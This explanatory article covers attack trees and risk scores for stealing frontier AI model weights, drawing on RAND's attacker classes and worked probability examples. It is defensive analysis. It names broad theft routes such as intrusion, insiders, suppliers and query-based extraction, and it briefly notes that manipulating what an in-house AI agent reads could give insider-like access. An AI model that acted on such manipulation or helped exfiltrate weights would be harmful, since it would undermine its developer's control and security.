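# Attack trees and risk scores for the theft of frontier AI model weights

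## Model weights, the attackers and the terms of risk

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal, shown at the top, into the steps that could achieve it. Security analysts often add risk scores, which rate how likely the steps are to succeed and how much harm would follow. Here the goal is to copy the weights of a frontier AI model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Analysts disagree about whether anyone can reliably score the steps, partly because they use a few words loosely, especially "attacker" and "likelihood".

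### What a thief gets, and what is still missing

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, argues in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the weights combine all of a model's costly inputs: computing power, training data and the developer's improvements to the training method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, though later models have cost far more. A rival needs all of these inputs to reproduce such weights independently, but a thief can avoid needing them by copying the file, which holds the investment "in a compact, executable form", as *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in service, puts it.

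The developer also loses control of a stolen copy. A developer who sells access over the internet can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but cannot do any of this when the copy runs on someone else's machines. The developer cannot take the copy back either. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

A thief who has the weights still needs two things to run the model. One is the architecture, the structure of the model before training begins, which RAND thinks a thief might infer from the weights. The other is computing power for inference, which means running the trained model. RAND estimated in 2024 that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word), or under $5 per million. That cost is hardly an obstacle for someone with a narrow purpose.

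*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a case in which training stays at the level of GPT-4 while the computing spent on running models grows a hundredfold. A thief who wants to run the model for millions of users then saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which falls about fourfold each year. The thief still has to pay the running costs, which would be much larger at the scale of today's leading services. The assumption about training looks doubtful, because *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), puts the growth of frontier training compute at roughly fivefold a year. But the point about running costs does not depend on that assumption.

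Even an attacker with enough money cannot always buy the chips needed to run a stolen model. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, a newsletter of July 2026, reports leaked remarks by Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who said he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get 16,000. He was talking about training, but chips being used for training are not available to run a model. The harm from a theft therefore depends a good deal on who ends up with the weights.

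### Why a file is easier to guard than an idea

An AI developer's algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind a model, are also worth stealing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare them with weights. Stolen weights give the thief a capability immediately, with no further research. An insight can't be run, but a well-equipped rival can apply it to successive generations of models, so it may be worth more in some respects.

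Insights are also far harder to contain than weights. They sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of the most valuable are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Weights are a discrete file, which RAND says can reach terabytes for frontier models. That size makes unauthorised copying easier to notice and block, and no employee could memorise the file. Developers use the weights constantly but rarely need anyone to read the whole file, so they can put the weights behind an interface that returns the model's answers and resists copying. The architecture lacks both protections because it is small and many researchers and engineers need to know it in detail.

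*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) treats exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of the owner's systems, as a game between a defender and an attacker who already controls the server that runs the model. The defender benefits from the large size of the weights and the predictability of what the server handles, mostly matrix multiplication and text. The attacker's main advantage is the enormous volume of legitimate traffic from customers' daily queries. The analysis leaves out physical theft of the storage device and uploads through a developer's laptop, against which the size of the weights is a weaker protection.

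Commercial use also makes the weights harder to isolate, because customers want the model online at all hours. *CloakLM* points out that developers tend to train on purpose-built clusters under fairly tight control, then serve the finished model from rented processors and shared data centres in many places. The weights stay the same across millions of requests, and a thief can choose the least well defended copy.

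### Five classes of attacking operation

Whether any of these defences holds depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions unchanged in 2026.

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attacker starts with | Typical cases |
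|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the organisation | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks by more experienced ones |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority targets |
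| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has far fewer resources but significant access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, across hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
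| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

The classes describe operations, so the same actor can appear in more than one. The leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations, which makes the term "an OC5 country" imprecise. A developer needs to know where its weights rank among such a country's targets, but it cannot see this.

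RAND's OC3 class combines two unlike attackers, insiders and outside gangs. An insider may have no budget and little hacking skill, yet hold a senior research post with access that a gang would spend months trying to get. RAND groups them because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, but it acknowledges that the measures overlap only partly, so a developer could well have strong defences against only one of them.

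Each budget covers one specific operation, and RAND warns that for a state, one more attack costs much less than developing the capability from nothing. An estimate that an intrusion costs $500,000 may therefore be right for a criminal group that has to buy the capability but far too high for an agency that already has it.

RAND pairs each class of attacker with a security level of the same number, SL1 to SL5, that should withstand it. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* carries a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3, which Reuters could not verify. If so, their defences cannot reliably stop ordinary state operations.

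### Likelihood, impact and risk

The usual definition of risk in this field comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, published in 2012, defines risk as typically a function of an event's adverse impact, meaning the amount of harm it would cause, and the likelihood that it occurs. A likelihood means little without a stated period or number of attempts.

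Defining risk as "a function of" likelihood and impact doesn't specify how to combine them. Analysts who have numbers for both can multiply them. For example, a 2% chance per year of a $500 million loss (invented figures) is an expected loss of $10 million a year. If they have only verbal ratings, such as "unlikely" and "severe", they can look up the combination in a grid, which might give "high". NIST allows quantitative, qualitative and semi-qualitative assessment. Semi-qualitative assessment usually uses numbers that stand for bands.

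Such numbers often form an ordinal scale, which shows only order, so a 4 is more than a 2 but not necessarily twice as much. In RAND's classes, for example, an OC4 operation may have a thousand times the budget of an OC2 operation.

Neither the impact nor the likelihood of weight theft is easy to rate. Part of the impact is the developer's lost advantage over competitors, which analysts can begin to price. The rest depends on what the model can do and what its new holder wants from it, and RAND describes assessing large-scale societal risk from models as a nascent field. Likelihood is also hard to rate because people use the word for several different quantities.

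### Attempt, success and the yearly chance

A claim that theft of a model's weights is "20% likely" could mean that there is a 20% chance that anyone attempts it this year, that an attempt has a 20% chance of success, or that there is a 20% chance of at least one successful theft this year. These call for different evidence. The chance of an attempt depends on attackers' motives and priorities, which depend partly on whether a comparable model is already free to download. The chance of success depends on the attacker's capacity and on the defences, so a developer can learn something about it by hiring people to attempt the theft. Estimating the chance of a successful theft this year requires evidence about both.

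NIST's glossary entry for *risk*, which collects definitions from many of the institute's publications, includes one that comes close to separating attempts from success. Under that definition, likelihood depends on how easy an exploit is, which bears on success, and on how often attackers are currently going after the target, which bears on attempts.

RAND's feasibility scores rate 38 attack vectors (distinct techniques that help an attacker reach the weights) from 1 to 5. Each score mainly estimates the chance that a single operation of a given class succeeds with a given vector. In an example from the RAND (2024) press release, an amateur has less than a 20% chance of succeeding with one such vector, while the most capable state has more than an 80% chance. These figures don't measure how many amateurs or states will try, and RAND notes that many attempts make at least one success more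 likely. However, RAND asked its experts to consider whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead given the costs and risks, so the scores also depend slightly on how likely an attempt is.

The link between the quantities is simple if attempts are independent of one another. If each of *n* attempts in a year succeeds with probability *p*, then all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and

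chance of at least one success in the year = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 5%, an invented figure, the chance of at least one success in a year is 5% with one attempt, about 40% with ten and about 92% with fifty. A defence that stops nineteen operations in twenty is therefore strong against a single opponent who tries once, but it will probably fail within the year against a steady stream of comparable operations.

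Assuming that attempts are independent can make the estimated risk too high or too low. Suppose all ten attempts rely on the same flaw, which has a 5% chance of being present and always works if it is. The attempts then succeed or fail together, so the yearly chance of success is 5%, not 40%. But attackers who learn from a failure may do better next time, in which case a *p* measured on first attempts is too low.

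The same yearly chance of theft can also come from very different situations, which the figure alone doesn't show. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one developer has a 20% chance of facing a single serious attempt, which would have a 50% chance of success. Another is certain to face one attempt, which would have a 10% chance of success. Both have a 10% yearly chance of theft. But if a foreign government decides next month to try to steal the first developer's model, that developer's chance rises to 50%, even though its defences haven't changed and it may see no sign of the decision.

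### Four positions

Analysts can respond to these difficulties in four ways. They can use the attack tree without scores, to find routes to the weights and see which defences close them. They can rate likelihood and impact on scales, accepting rough categories in return for a ranking that is quick to produce and read. They can estimate probabilities and state how uncertain each is, so that others can combine the estimates and later check them. Or they can fix the attacker's capacity in advance, say at OC4, and ask whether the defence would withstand it, without estimating how likely such an attack is.

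These positions differ on whether anyone can meaningfully estimate the likelihood of an attack by a state whose resources and intentions are hidden. They also differ on whether experts who rate the same attack agree with one another, and whether their ratings predict what attackers do.

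## Attack trees of weight theft, and the case for using them without scores

Without scores, an analyst has only the structure of the attack tree, meaning its steps and how they combine. The analyst can still answer some useful questions about weight theft from structure alone, although most of the people who developed the method also wanted numbers.

### From missile failures to attack trees

In the early 1960s, engineers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree to study what could go wrong in the launch system of the Minuteman missile. They put an unwanted event at the top of a diagram and traced it down through the combinations of component failures that could cause it. Jonathan Weiss, also of Bell Laboratories, adapted the layout to deliberate attacks. He presented his "threat trees" at an American computer security conference in 1991 as a way to meet a military standard that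 applied to AT&T's work on command and control systems.

It is hard to say when threat trees became attack trees. *Attack Tree Origins*, a short history by Amenaza Technologies, which sells software for the method, suggests the late 1980s or early 1990s and says that much of the early research took place inside an intelligence agency. By 1998 a working group with funding from the US National Security Agency had a mature version. Two NSA employees published it that year with the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and an official from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

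*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999), a magazine article for working programmers, explained the method, and most later work starts from it. Scores were part of Schneier's idea from the beginning. The patent he filed for in December 1996 already attaches values to the steps, from feasible-or-infeasible labels to cost, time and probability. Using the tree without scores therefore leaves out part of what he proposed.

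Schneier explained attack trees through examples and did not formally define them, which other researchers criticized (Mantel and Probst, 2019). Mauw and Oostdijk gave a formal definition in 2005.

### How steps combine

Schneier's example is a safe. The goal of opening it is at the top of the tree, and below it are four ways to do so: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of them is enough, so the goal is an OR node. Further down, an attacker who wants to overhear the combination has to listen in on a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination aloud. Overhearing the combination is therefore an AND node, because it needs all of its children. The steps at the bottom, which the analyst doesn't break down any further, are leaf steps.

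To use the tree, Schneier marks each leaf as possible or impossible and works upwards. An OR node is possible if any child is possible, and an AND node only if every child is. Under his invented markings, only two attacks on the safe are possible: cutting it open and bribing the owner for the combination.

Mauw and Oostdijk use the example of getting a free lunch. One way is to "eat and run", which means ordering a meal and leaving without paying. They define an attack as a multiset of leaf steps, a collection that records how many times each step occurs but not the order. An attack that needs an action twice therefore differs from one that needs it once. The meaning of a tree is the set of all attacks it describes, which they call an attack suite. Two analysts can therefore group the same steps under different headings and still have equivalent trees, provided both trees produce the same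 attacks.

### A small tree for stolen weights

The following tree is a teaching example and far smaller than any real one. Its steps stay at the level of broad categories.

**Goal: a copy of the weights outside the company** (OR: any one path is enough)

- **Path A, intrusion from outside** (AND: all three steps)
  - a1: gain a foothold in the company's network
  - a2: extend that access to the weight store
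  - a3: move the data out
- **Path B, insider** (AND: both steps)
  - b1: an insider already has access to the weights
  - a3: move the data out
- **Path C, supplier** (AND: all three steps)
  - c1: compromise a supplier whose products or staff reach into the company
  - a2: extend that access to the weight store
  - a3: move the data out

Written as logic, the tree becomes:

goal = (a1 AND a2 AND a3) OR (b1 AND a3) OR (c1 AND a2 AND a3)

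Each bracket gives a candidate for a minimal attack set, a set of leaf steps that together achieve the goal but no longer do so if any one is removed. All three candidates qualify, so the minimal attack sets are {a1, a2, a3}, {b1, a3} and {c1, a2, a3}. For example, an intruder who has a foothold and a way to move data out but hasn't reached the weight store has no weights to move. An insider who has access but can't get the data out also fails, because the goal is a copy outside the company.

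Other combinations also achieve the goal, but they include unnecessary steps. For example, an attacker could gain a foothold, recruit an insider and move the data out ({a1, b1, a3}), but the foothold adds nothing. The five leaf steps allow 32 combinations, of which 11 achieve the goal. Each of the 11 contains at least one of the three minimal sets, so an analyst who finds those sets has accounted for every attack the tree allows.

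Factoring the expression, as one would in ordinary algebra, brings out something that is easy to miss in the diagram:

goal = a3 AND (b1 OR (a2 AND (a1 OR c1)))

Step a3, moving the data out, is outside the brackets, so every path needs it. Step a2, reaching the weight store, is part of two paths, and each of the other three steps is part of only one.

| Step that the developer blocks completely | Intrusion (A) | Insider (B) | Supplier (C) |
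|---|---|---|---|
| a1, foothold | closed | open | open |
| a2, reaching the weight store | closed | open | closed |
| a3, moving the data out | closed | closed | closed |
| b1, insider access | open | closed | open |
| c1, supplier compromise | open | open | closed |

The table also lists the smallest sets of defences that would block every attack. Blocking a3 alone is enough. A developer that can't block a3 has to block both a2 and b1. If it can't block a2 either, it has to block a1, b1 and c1.

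### Shared steps, order and defences

In a strict tree each node has only one parent, so a3 has to appear three times. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) surveys models that use directed acyclic graphs, a more general kind of diagram whose arrows never form a loop. Such a graph can have a single a3 with three parents. A reader of the tree who mistakes the three copies for separate steps may plan three defences where one would do, and will get the arithmetic wrong if they later add probabilities.

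The opposite mistake is to draw two steps as one. Step a3, "move the data out", covers both sending the weights over a network and carrying a storage device through the door, but limiting outgoing network traffic stops only the first. Suppose only an insider can carry a device out. Splitting a3 into a network step, n, and a physical step, p, gives four minimal attack sets: {a1, a2, n}, {b1, n}, {b1, p} and {c1, a2, n}. No step now lies on every path. Blocking n closes the tree only if the developer also blocks p or b1. Blocking a2 and b1 together still closes it, as does blocking a1, b1 and c1. So a3 lay on every path partly because the analyst described it so coarsely. A developer should try splitting any step that seems to lie on every path before spending money to block it.

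Plain AND nodes also ignore order. An intruder has to reach the weight store before moving anything out of it, but {a1, a2, a3} would look the same if the steps could happen in any order. *Security Risk Assessment with Attack Trees* (Jakšić, Herzner and Verma, 2020) therefore also uses a "sequential AND" node, SAND. Order matters mostly for detection. A developer that notices a foothold still has two steps to stop the theft. An insider starts with access, so there may be nothing to notice until the data moves.

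*Attack–Defense Trees*, by Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, allows nodes for defensive measures at any level of the tree, so that an analyst can represent the moves of both sides. In the example tree (with a3 undivided), the developer might attach a defence to a3 that limits how much data can leave the weight store. An attacker might find a way round the limit, which the analyst adds beneath the defence as a new attack step, e1. Moving the data out now requires e1 as well, so the minimal attack sets become {a1, a2, a3, e1}, {b1, a3, e1} and {c1, a2, a3, e1}. If the developer had put a comparable defence on the foothold instead, only the set for outside intrusion would have grown.

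### The case for stopping at the structure

These derivations do not depend on who the attacker is. A criminal gang and a state operation both have to move the data out, and a foreign government's secret decision to try to steal the weights would not change the tree. A developer that cannot learn about such decisions can still see that its controls on insiders do not prevent attacks through suppliers.

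Drawing the tree also exposes gaps that a list of security products does not. The analyst writes the existing defences next to each leaf, and some leaves have none. Schneier's longer example is an attack tree for the email encryption program PGP, whose users used to argue about the length of their encryption keys. The tree lists code-breaking alongside many other ways to read someone's mail, such as recording their keystrokes or photographing the screen, and a longer key has no effect on any of these. Schneier concluded that the choice of algorithm and key length was probably the least important influence on PGP's overall security. He also used trees to list the assumptions a system's security depends on, such as that nobody could successfully bribe PGP's programmers.

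An attack tree's structure is easier to dispute than its scores, because a colleague who thinks a branch is missing can name it for others to consider, while one who would have rated a step 4 instead of 3 has much less to point to. *Attack Trees Workshop*, dgmstuart's notes from attending a session on the method, records that the UK's Student Loans Company took up attack trees after finding that it had no process for discovering risks. It wanted something written down that others could criticise and repeat. The notes include this advice about scoring: "Don't get hung up on the specific numbers: kill those conversations quickly".

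Research has given people reason to distrust numerical measures of security. Verendel (2009), in *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, surveyed a large part of the work on quantifying security published between 1981 and 2008. He classified the methods by what they measured, what they assumed and how they were validated. He found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear" and could not tell which results held for systems in operation. Many of the methods came from fields such as economics and reliability theory, where they had worked on other problems.

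That survey is old, and a lack of validation doesn't prove that the numbers were wrong. *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, a reply on the Shostack + Friends security blog, objects that Verendel's target, the idea that numbers can correctly represent "security", is too broad. The reply argues that nobody can put a correct number on health either, but doctors usefully measure many aspects of it. The objection is fair, and it supports narrow measurements, such as how long a hired team takes to get from a foothold to the weight store. It does little to justify a single figure for the likelihood of theft. The lack of evidence from working systems that Verendel found also affects trees without scores, since a company that draws them may or may not suffer fewer thefts.

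*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016), by a Microsoft researcher, makes a more philosophical argument that supports the structural position up to a point. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because a break-in may still be to come. A claim that a set of defences is sufficient can therefore be tested, because one successful attack would refute it, but an undated prediction that an attack will happen can never be refuted.

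Likelihood scores for weight theft often have this weakness, and stating a time period only partly fixes it. Suppose, as an invented example, that one estimate gives a developer a 2% chance of theft per year and another gives 0.2%. If the yearly chances are independent, the probability of ten years without a theft is about 82% on the higher estimate and 98% on the lower. Ten years without a theft would therefore be weak evidence for choosing between them, even though they differ tenfold. It is much easier to refute the tree's claim that these three paths are the only ways to the goal, because a single theft by a fourth route would be enough, as long as the developer finds out how it happened.

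British official guidance supports using attack trees but does not endorse using them alone. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, offers organisations what it calls a toolbox for managing risk. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the toolbox has sections on attack trees, threat modelling and scenarios. UKAuthority's *NCSC updates cyber risk management guidance* also lists one on using qualitative and quantitative information. An organisation that follows the NCSC therefore has both trees and numbers available. *Performing threat modelling*, from the government's Central Digital and Data Office, tells teams to gather information on attackers' motivation, intent and capability before they model threats.

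Even dgmstuart's notes, which are sceptical of numbers, end up using scores, because the organisers had found that they needed some way to tell which risks they cared about more. Participants rated each attack by its cost, complexity, consequences and reward for the attacker, and by the damage to the victim, and wrote down their evidence. They were told not to talk about likelihood.

### Attacks that nobody put in the tree

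Every conclusion from an attack tree holds only for the attacks in it, and Schneier concedes that the analyst may always have forgotten one. He recommends thinking of as many attacks as possible, giving the tree to someone else to extend, and repeating the process, over several months if necessary. This will find more attacks, but it doesn't show when the tree is complete.

Even a careful defender can miss an attack. Herley describes attackers who "step outside" the defender's model with a method that nobody had considered or known about. Mathematical proof doesn't solve this, because any proof of security starts from assumptions about what an attacker can and can't do. Böhme (2024) observes in *Guarantees in Security* that attackers keep finding flaws even in systems with provable security. It follows from the logic of the example tree that A3 lies on every path in it, but whether A3 lies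 on every path to a real company's weights is an empirical question.

Attacks missing from the example tree are easy to find. An outsider might send a deployed model many questions and use the answers to build an approximation of its weights. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), a paper by security researchers at Intel, classes this sort of theft as extraction and distinguishes reading an asset in full from inferring its properties through use. Extraction needs no foothold or insider, and it involves no unusual transfer of data because the answers leave as ordinary customer traffic. The tree's goal as worded excludes extraction, since an approximation is not a copy of the weights, but a developer whose main worry is a rival with an equivalent model would want to word the goal to include it. The tree also omits AI agents that can run code inside the company.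 An attacker who manipulates what such an agent reads might gain something close to an insider's access without recruiting anyone.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues think that analysts are likely to miss things when they work in the usual direction, starting from an attack and asking how it could happen. That approach requires seeing into every part of the system, and modern AI systems run across many sets of infrastructure, some of which belong to other firms. In Path C, for example, the developer can write "compromise a supplier" as a leaf but usually can't see enough of the supplier's systems to break that leaf down. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues propose that the analyst instead work from the bottom up, taking each weakness already identified in a product and asking what it would let an attacker do to each of eight kinds of asset, one of which is the model's parameters, including its weights.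 For components from outside, the analyst writes down an assumption about how secure they are.

This should catch some chains that an analyst working down from the goal would miss, particularly where an ordinary software flaw makes an attack on the model possible. But it starts from weaknesses that somebody has identified, so it too misses any zero-day (a software flaw that the vendor and defenders don't yet know of or haven't yet mitigated). Automatic tools, several of which Mantel and Probst cite, can generate trees from a description of a system, and fatigue doesn't affect them. But they can't include a route that the description leaves out, such as a cleaner with a key.

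Outsiders can't do much to help, because no frontier developer appears to have published a full attack tree for its own weights. The nearest public equivalent, RAND's list of 38 attack vectors, doesn't set out which combinations would work against a particular company. Developers are understandably reluctant to publish, since a tree with the defences filled in would show a thief which routes are undefended. They can therefore use Schneier's remedy of passing the tree to someone else only with people they already trust, who may well share their blind spots.

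### Whether trees help people find threats

An incomplete tree can still be useful if drawing it helps people find more attacks than they otherwise would. Andreas Opdahl and Guttorm Sindre tested this in two experiments, published in 2009 as *Experimental comparison of attack trees and misuse cases for security threat identification*. Misuse cases, the rival technique, take a common kind of software design diagram that shows what ordinary users do with a system, and add hostile users and what they try to do.

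The experiments had 28 and 35 participants, all students. Each person worked alone on two threat-finding tasks, using attack trees for one and misuse cases for the other. Opdahl and Sindre varied the order of both techniques and tasks so that practice or fatigue would not favour either technique. They counted the threats each person found, looked at which types came up, and gave out a questionnaire about the techniques. The one difference between the experiments was that participants in the second received a ready-made diagram of the system's ordinary uses as a starting point.

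Participants found more threats with attack trees, and the advantage was clearer in the first experiment, where they had no diagram to start from. They liked the two techniques about equally, and a person's opinion of a technique was unrelated to how well they did with it. So a team's enthusiasm for attack trees is poor evidence that the trees are helping it find threats.

*Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (Karpati, Redda and colleagues, 2014) repeated the comparison with practitioners at their workplace, because students may not behave like professionals. The practitioners again tended to find more threats with attack trees. With misuse cases, they tended to find threats that belong to earlier stages of development, so the researchers recommended using both.

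These results favour trees over another type of diagram, but they don't show how much better trees are than a good list or an hour of unstructured thought. Counting threats gives a trivial threat the same weight as a disastrous one and leaves out any that every participant missed. The participants also worked individually, whereas Schneier's procedure depends on other people adding to the tree. None of them analysed a system like a frontier developer's, with a state as the possible attacker.

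### Which gap to close first

Even if the tree is good enough, a developer has a limited budget and more gaps than it can close at once. Without scores, the tree gives only partial guidance on which gaps to close first.

An attack tree without scores can still show that some defences are better than others. Blocking a2, the step to the weight store, closes both the intrusion path and the supplier path, while blocking the foothold closes only the intrusion path. If the two defences cost the same and work equally well, protecting the weight store is the better purchase whoever the attacker is. By the same reasoning, a complete block on moving the data out is better than any other single defence. These comparisons need no estimate of likelihood because the better defence closes every path that the worse one closes, and more.

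The method fails when two defences close different paths. Protecting the weight store stops intruders and compromised suppliers but not insiders, while tighter control of insiders stops only insiders. Counting paths would favour protecting the weight store by two to one, but that implicitly treats the three paths as equally dangerous. Counting steps is no better. The insider path might seem the easiest because it has two steps and the others have three, but an analyst could bring it up to three by splitting b1 into "recruit an employee" and "get that employee into the right post". Step counts are also misleading in Schneier's PGP tree, where breaking the encryption is a single step but far harder than most of the alternatives. When he called those alternatives easier, he added a judgement of difficulty that isn't in the diagram.

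Another difficulty with "equally well" is that the tree treats a step as either blocked or open, while real defences mostly make a step harder. A developer can't simply stop data from leaving, for example, because a commercial model sends data to customers all day. A partial barrier at a3 may be worth less than a nearly complete one at a2 and b1, even though a3 lies on every path. Comparing them requires an estimate of how much each barrier reduces an attacker's chance of success, and that estimate is a score.

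Larger trees make the shortage of guidance worse. If a theft takes three stages and each stage has ten alternative techniques, 30 leaf steps produce 1,000 minimal attack sets. Blocking all ten techniques at any one stage blocks all 1,000 sets, but the tree alone doesn't show which stage to choose. Analysts usually shrink such a tree by removing steps the attacker couldn't or wouldn't take. Schneier, for example, remarks that a company worried about bored graduate students can usually ignore bribery, while one worried about organised crime can't. Marking steps possible or impossible is itself a two-value score that depends on a view of the attacker, so an analyst who won't take such a view has to keep every branch.

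Leaving out scores also makes trees harder to reuse. Schneier wanted people to reuse one another's trees, so that someone who relied on a safe or an encryption program would need only the value at the top of its tree, not the details below. A cloud provider might tell an AI developer how hard its systems are to break into, but it is much less likely to share a diagram of how to do it. Without values, the developer can neither break leaf c1 into smaller steps nor estimate how hard it is.

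Herley's argument, which supported the structural position earlier, counts against it here. Nobody can refute a claim that a given defence is necessary, because that would take a system known to be secure without it, and nobody can observe such a system. People therefore add defences in response to new attacks, but nothing ever shows that one can be removed. Herley's example is the advice to use a different password for every account. Someone with 100 accounts and passwords of moderate strength would have to remember 4,525 random bits, equivalent to memorising the first 1,362 places of π. Each password rule makes sense against some attack, but nobody can follow them all, and they aren't ranked by importance. An attack tree that gains a branch whenever someone thinks of an attack can likewise leave a security team with more defences than it can implement and no ranking of them.

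To the complaint that nobody has probabilities for many attacks, Herley replies that people who reject probabilities still end up deciding which assumptions seem more plausible, which is the same kind of subjective judgement, only unwritten. He also suggests making claims about a defence testable by stating the conditions under which it should make a visible difference. For example, a developer could give a hired team a foothold in its network and see whether the team reaches the weight store, with and without a new control. If the control makes no difference over enough trials, the claim that it helps under those conditions fails. The test doesn't require an estimate of how often real attackers get a foothold.

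Tests of this kind can show that a particular control at a2 does little, or that it is very effective against a team of that skill. They can't determine whether to spend the next million dollars on the weight store or on checking insiders. That choice depends on how often insiders betray the developer, how often intruders attack, and how closely the hired team resembles those intruders, none of which appears in the tree.

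## How values for single steps are combined up the tree

To compare defences that close different paths, an analyst can give each leaf step a value, such as its cost to the attacker, the skill it takes or its chance of success, and combine the values up the tree to the goal. The rule for combining them depends on what the analyst wants to know, and the most obvious way to calculate the chance of theft gives the wrong answer when paths share a step. All the values for the weight-theft tree below are invented.

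### Rules for AND and OR nodes

Cost is the simplest value to combine. At an AND node the analyst adds the children's costs, and at an OR node the analyst takes the lowest, assuming the attacker chooses the cheapest option.

Suppose the attacker's costs, in units of $100,000, are 2 for gaining a foothold (a1), 3 for reaching the weight store (a2), 4 for moving the data out (a3), 6 for insider access (b1) and 8 for compromising a supplier (c1). Adding the costs of the steps on each path gives 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 for the intrusion path, 6 + 4 = 10 for the insider path and 8 + 3 + 4 = 15 for the supplier path. The goal is an OR node, so its cost is the lowest of these, 9.

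When the values are probabilities, each leaf holds the chance that its step succeeds if one operation attempts it. The usual rules assume that the steps are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't change the chances of the others. An AND node succeeds only if all its children succeed, so its chance of success is the product of theirs. An OR node fails only if all its children fail, so its chance of success is 1 − ∏(1 − *p*), where *p* is each child's chance of success and ∏(1 − *p*) is the product of the children's chances of failure.

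For two children with probabilities *p* and *q*, the OR rule gives *p* + *q* − *pq*. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga, 2023) applies the rule to a seal that can fail in two ways, one with a chance of about one in a million and the other far less likely. The *pq* term is then negligible, and an engineer could simply add the chances. Attackers succeed at single steps much more often than that, so a security analyst can't ignore the *pq* term.

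*Quantitative Questions on Attack-Defense Trees* (2012) treats quantitative analysis as a matter of answering specific questions, such as the minimum cost of an attack or how long it takes to detect one. The rules follow from the question:

| Question about the goal | At an AND node | At an OR node |
|---|---|---|
| What does the cheapest attack cost? | Add | Take the minimum |
| How long does the fastest attack take, one step at a time? | Add | Take the minimum |
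| How long does it take if steps can run in parallel? | Take the maximum | Take the minimum |
| What is the lowest level of skill that is enough? | Take the maximum | Take the minimum |
| What is the chance of the likeliest single attack? | Multiply | Take the maximum |
| What is the chance of success if the attacker tries everything? | Multiply | 1 − ∏(1 − *p*) |

### Three figures for the same theft

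Suppose the chances of success are 0.8 for a1, 0.5 for a2, 0.2 for a3, 0.3 for b1 and 0.4 for c1. The intrusion path succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 8%. The insider path has a 6% chance and the supplier path 4%. An attacker who has to commit to one path does best with intrusion.

An attacker who tries all the steps has a better chance. The factored form of the tree, a3 AND (b1 OR (a2 AND (a1 OR c1))), gives the total from the inside out:

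- a foothold or a compromised supplier: 1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88
- and then the weight store: 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.44
- or an insider with access: 1 − 0.56 × 0.7 = 0.608
- and then moving the data out: 0.608 × 0.2 = 0.1216, or 12.2%

An analyst might instead apply the OR rule to the three separate paths, whose chances are 8%, 6% and 4%. That gives 1 − 0.92 × 0.94 × 0.96, or 17.0%. The calculation counts a3 three times and a2 twice, as if the attacker got a new, independent chance each time.

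| Figure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| 8% | How likely is success if the attacker takes only the best single path? |
| 12.2% | How likely is success if one operation attempts all five steps, each once? |
| 17.0% | How likely is at least one success if three unconnected operations take one path each and make their own attempt at every step? |

So 17.0% is correct if a node with several parents means that the attacker performs the step more than once, as it does in Mauw and Oostdijk's *Foundations of Attack Trees*. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) compares this reading with one in which performing the step once is enough for every parent. In its example, an intruder must pass a turnstile and then a door. Distracting the guard at the turnstile costs $30, following an employee through the door costs $80, and a forged badge costs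 $100. If one badge opens both, the cheapest attack costs $100. If the intruder needs a new badge each time, it costs $110, because distracting the guard and following an employee is then cheaper than forging two badges.

For weight theft, the right total depends on what stands in the attacker's way. If a3 depends on whether one limit on outgoing data works against this attacker, a second path meets the same limit and doesn't give the attacker another chance, so the total is 12.2%. Three gangs that use different methods and have no contact are closer to the 17.0% case, provided that one gang's success doesn't make another's more likely.

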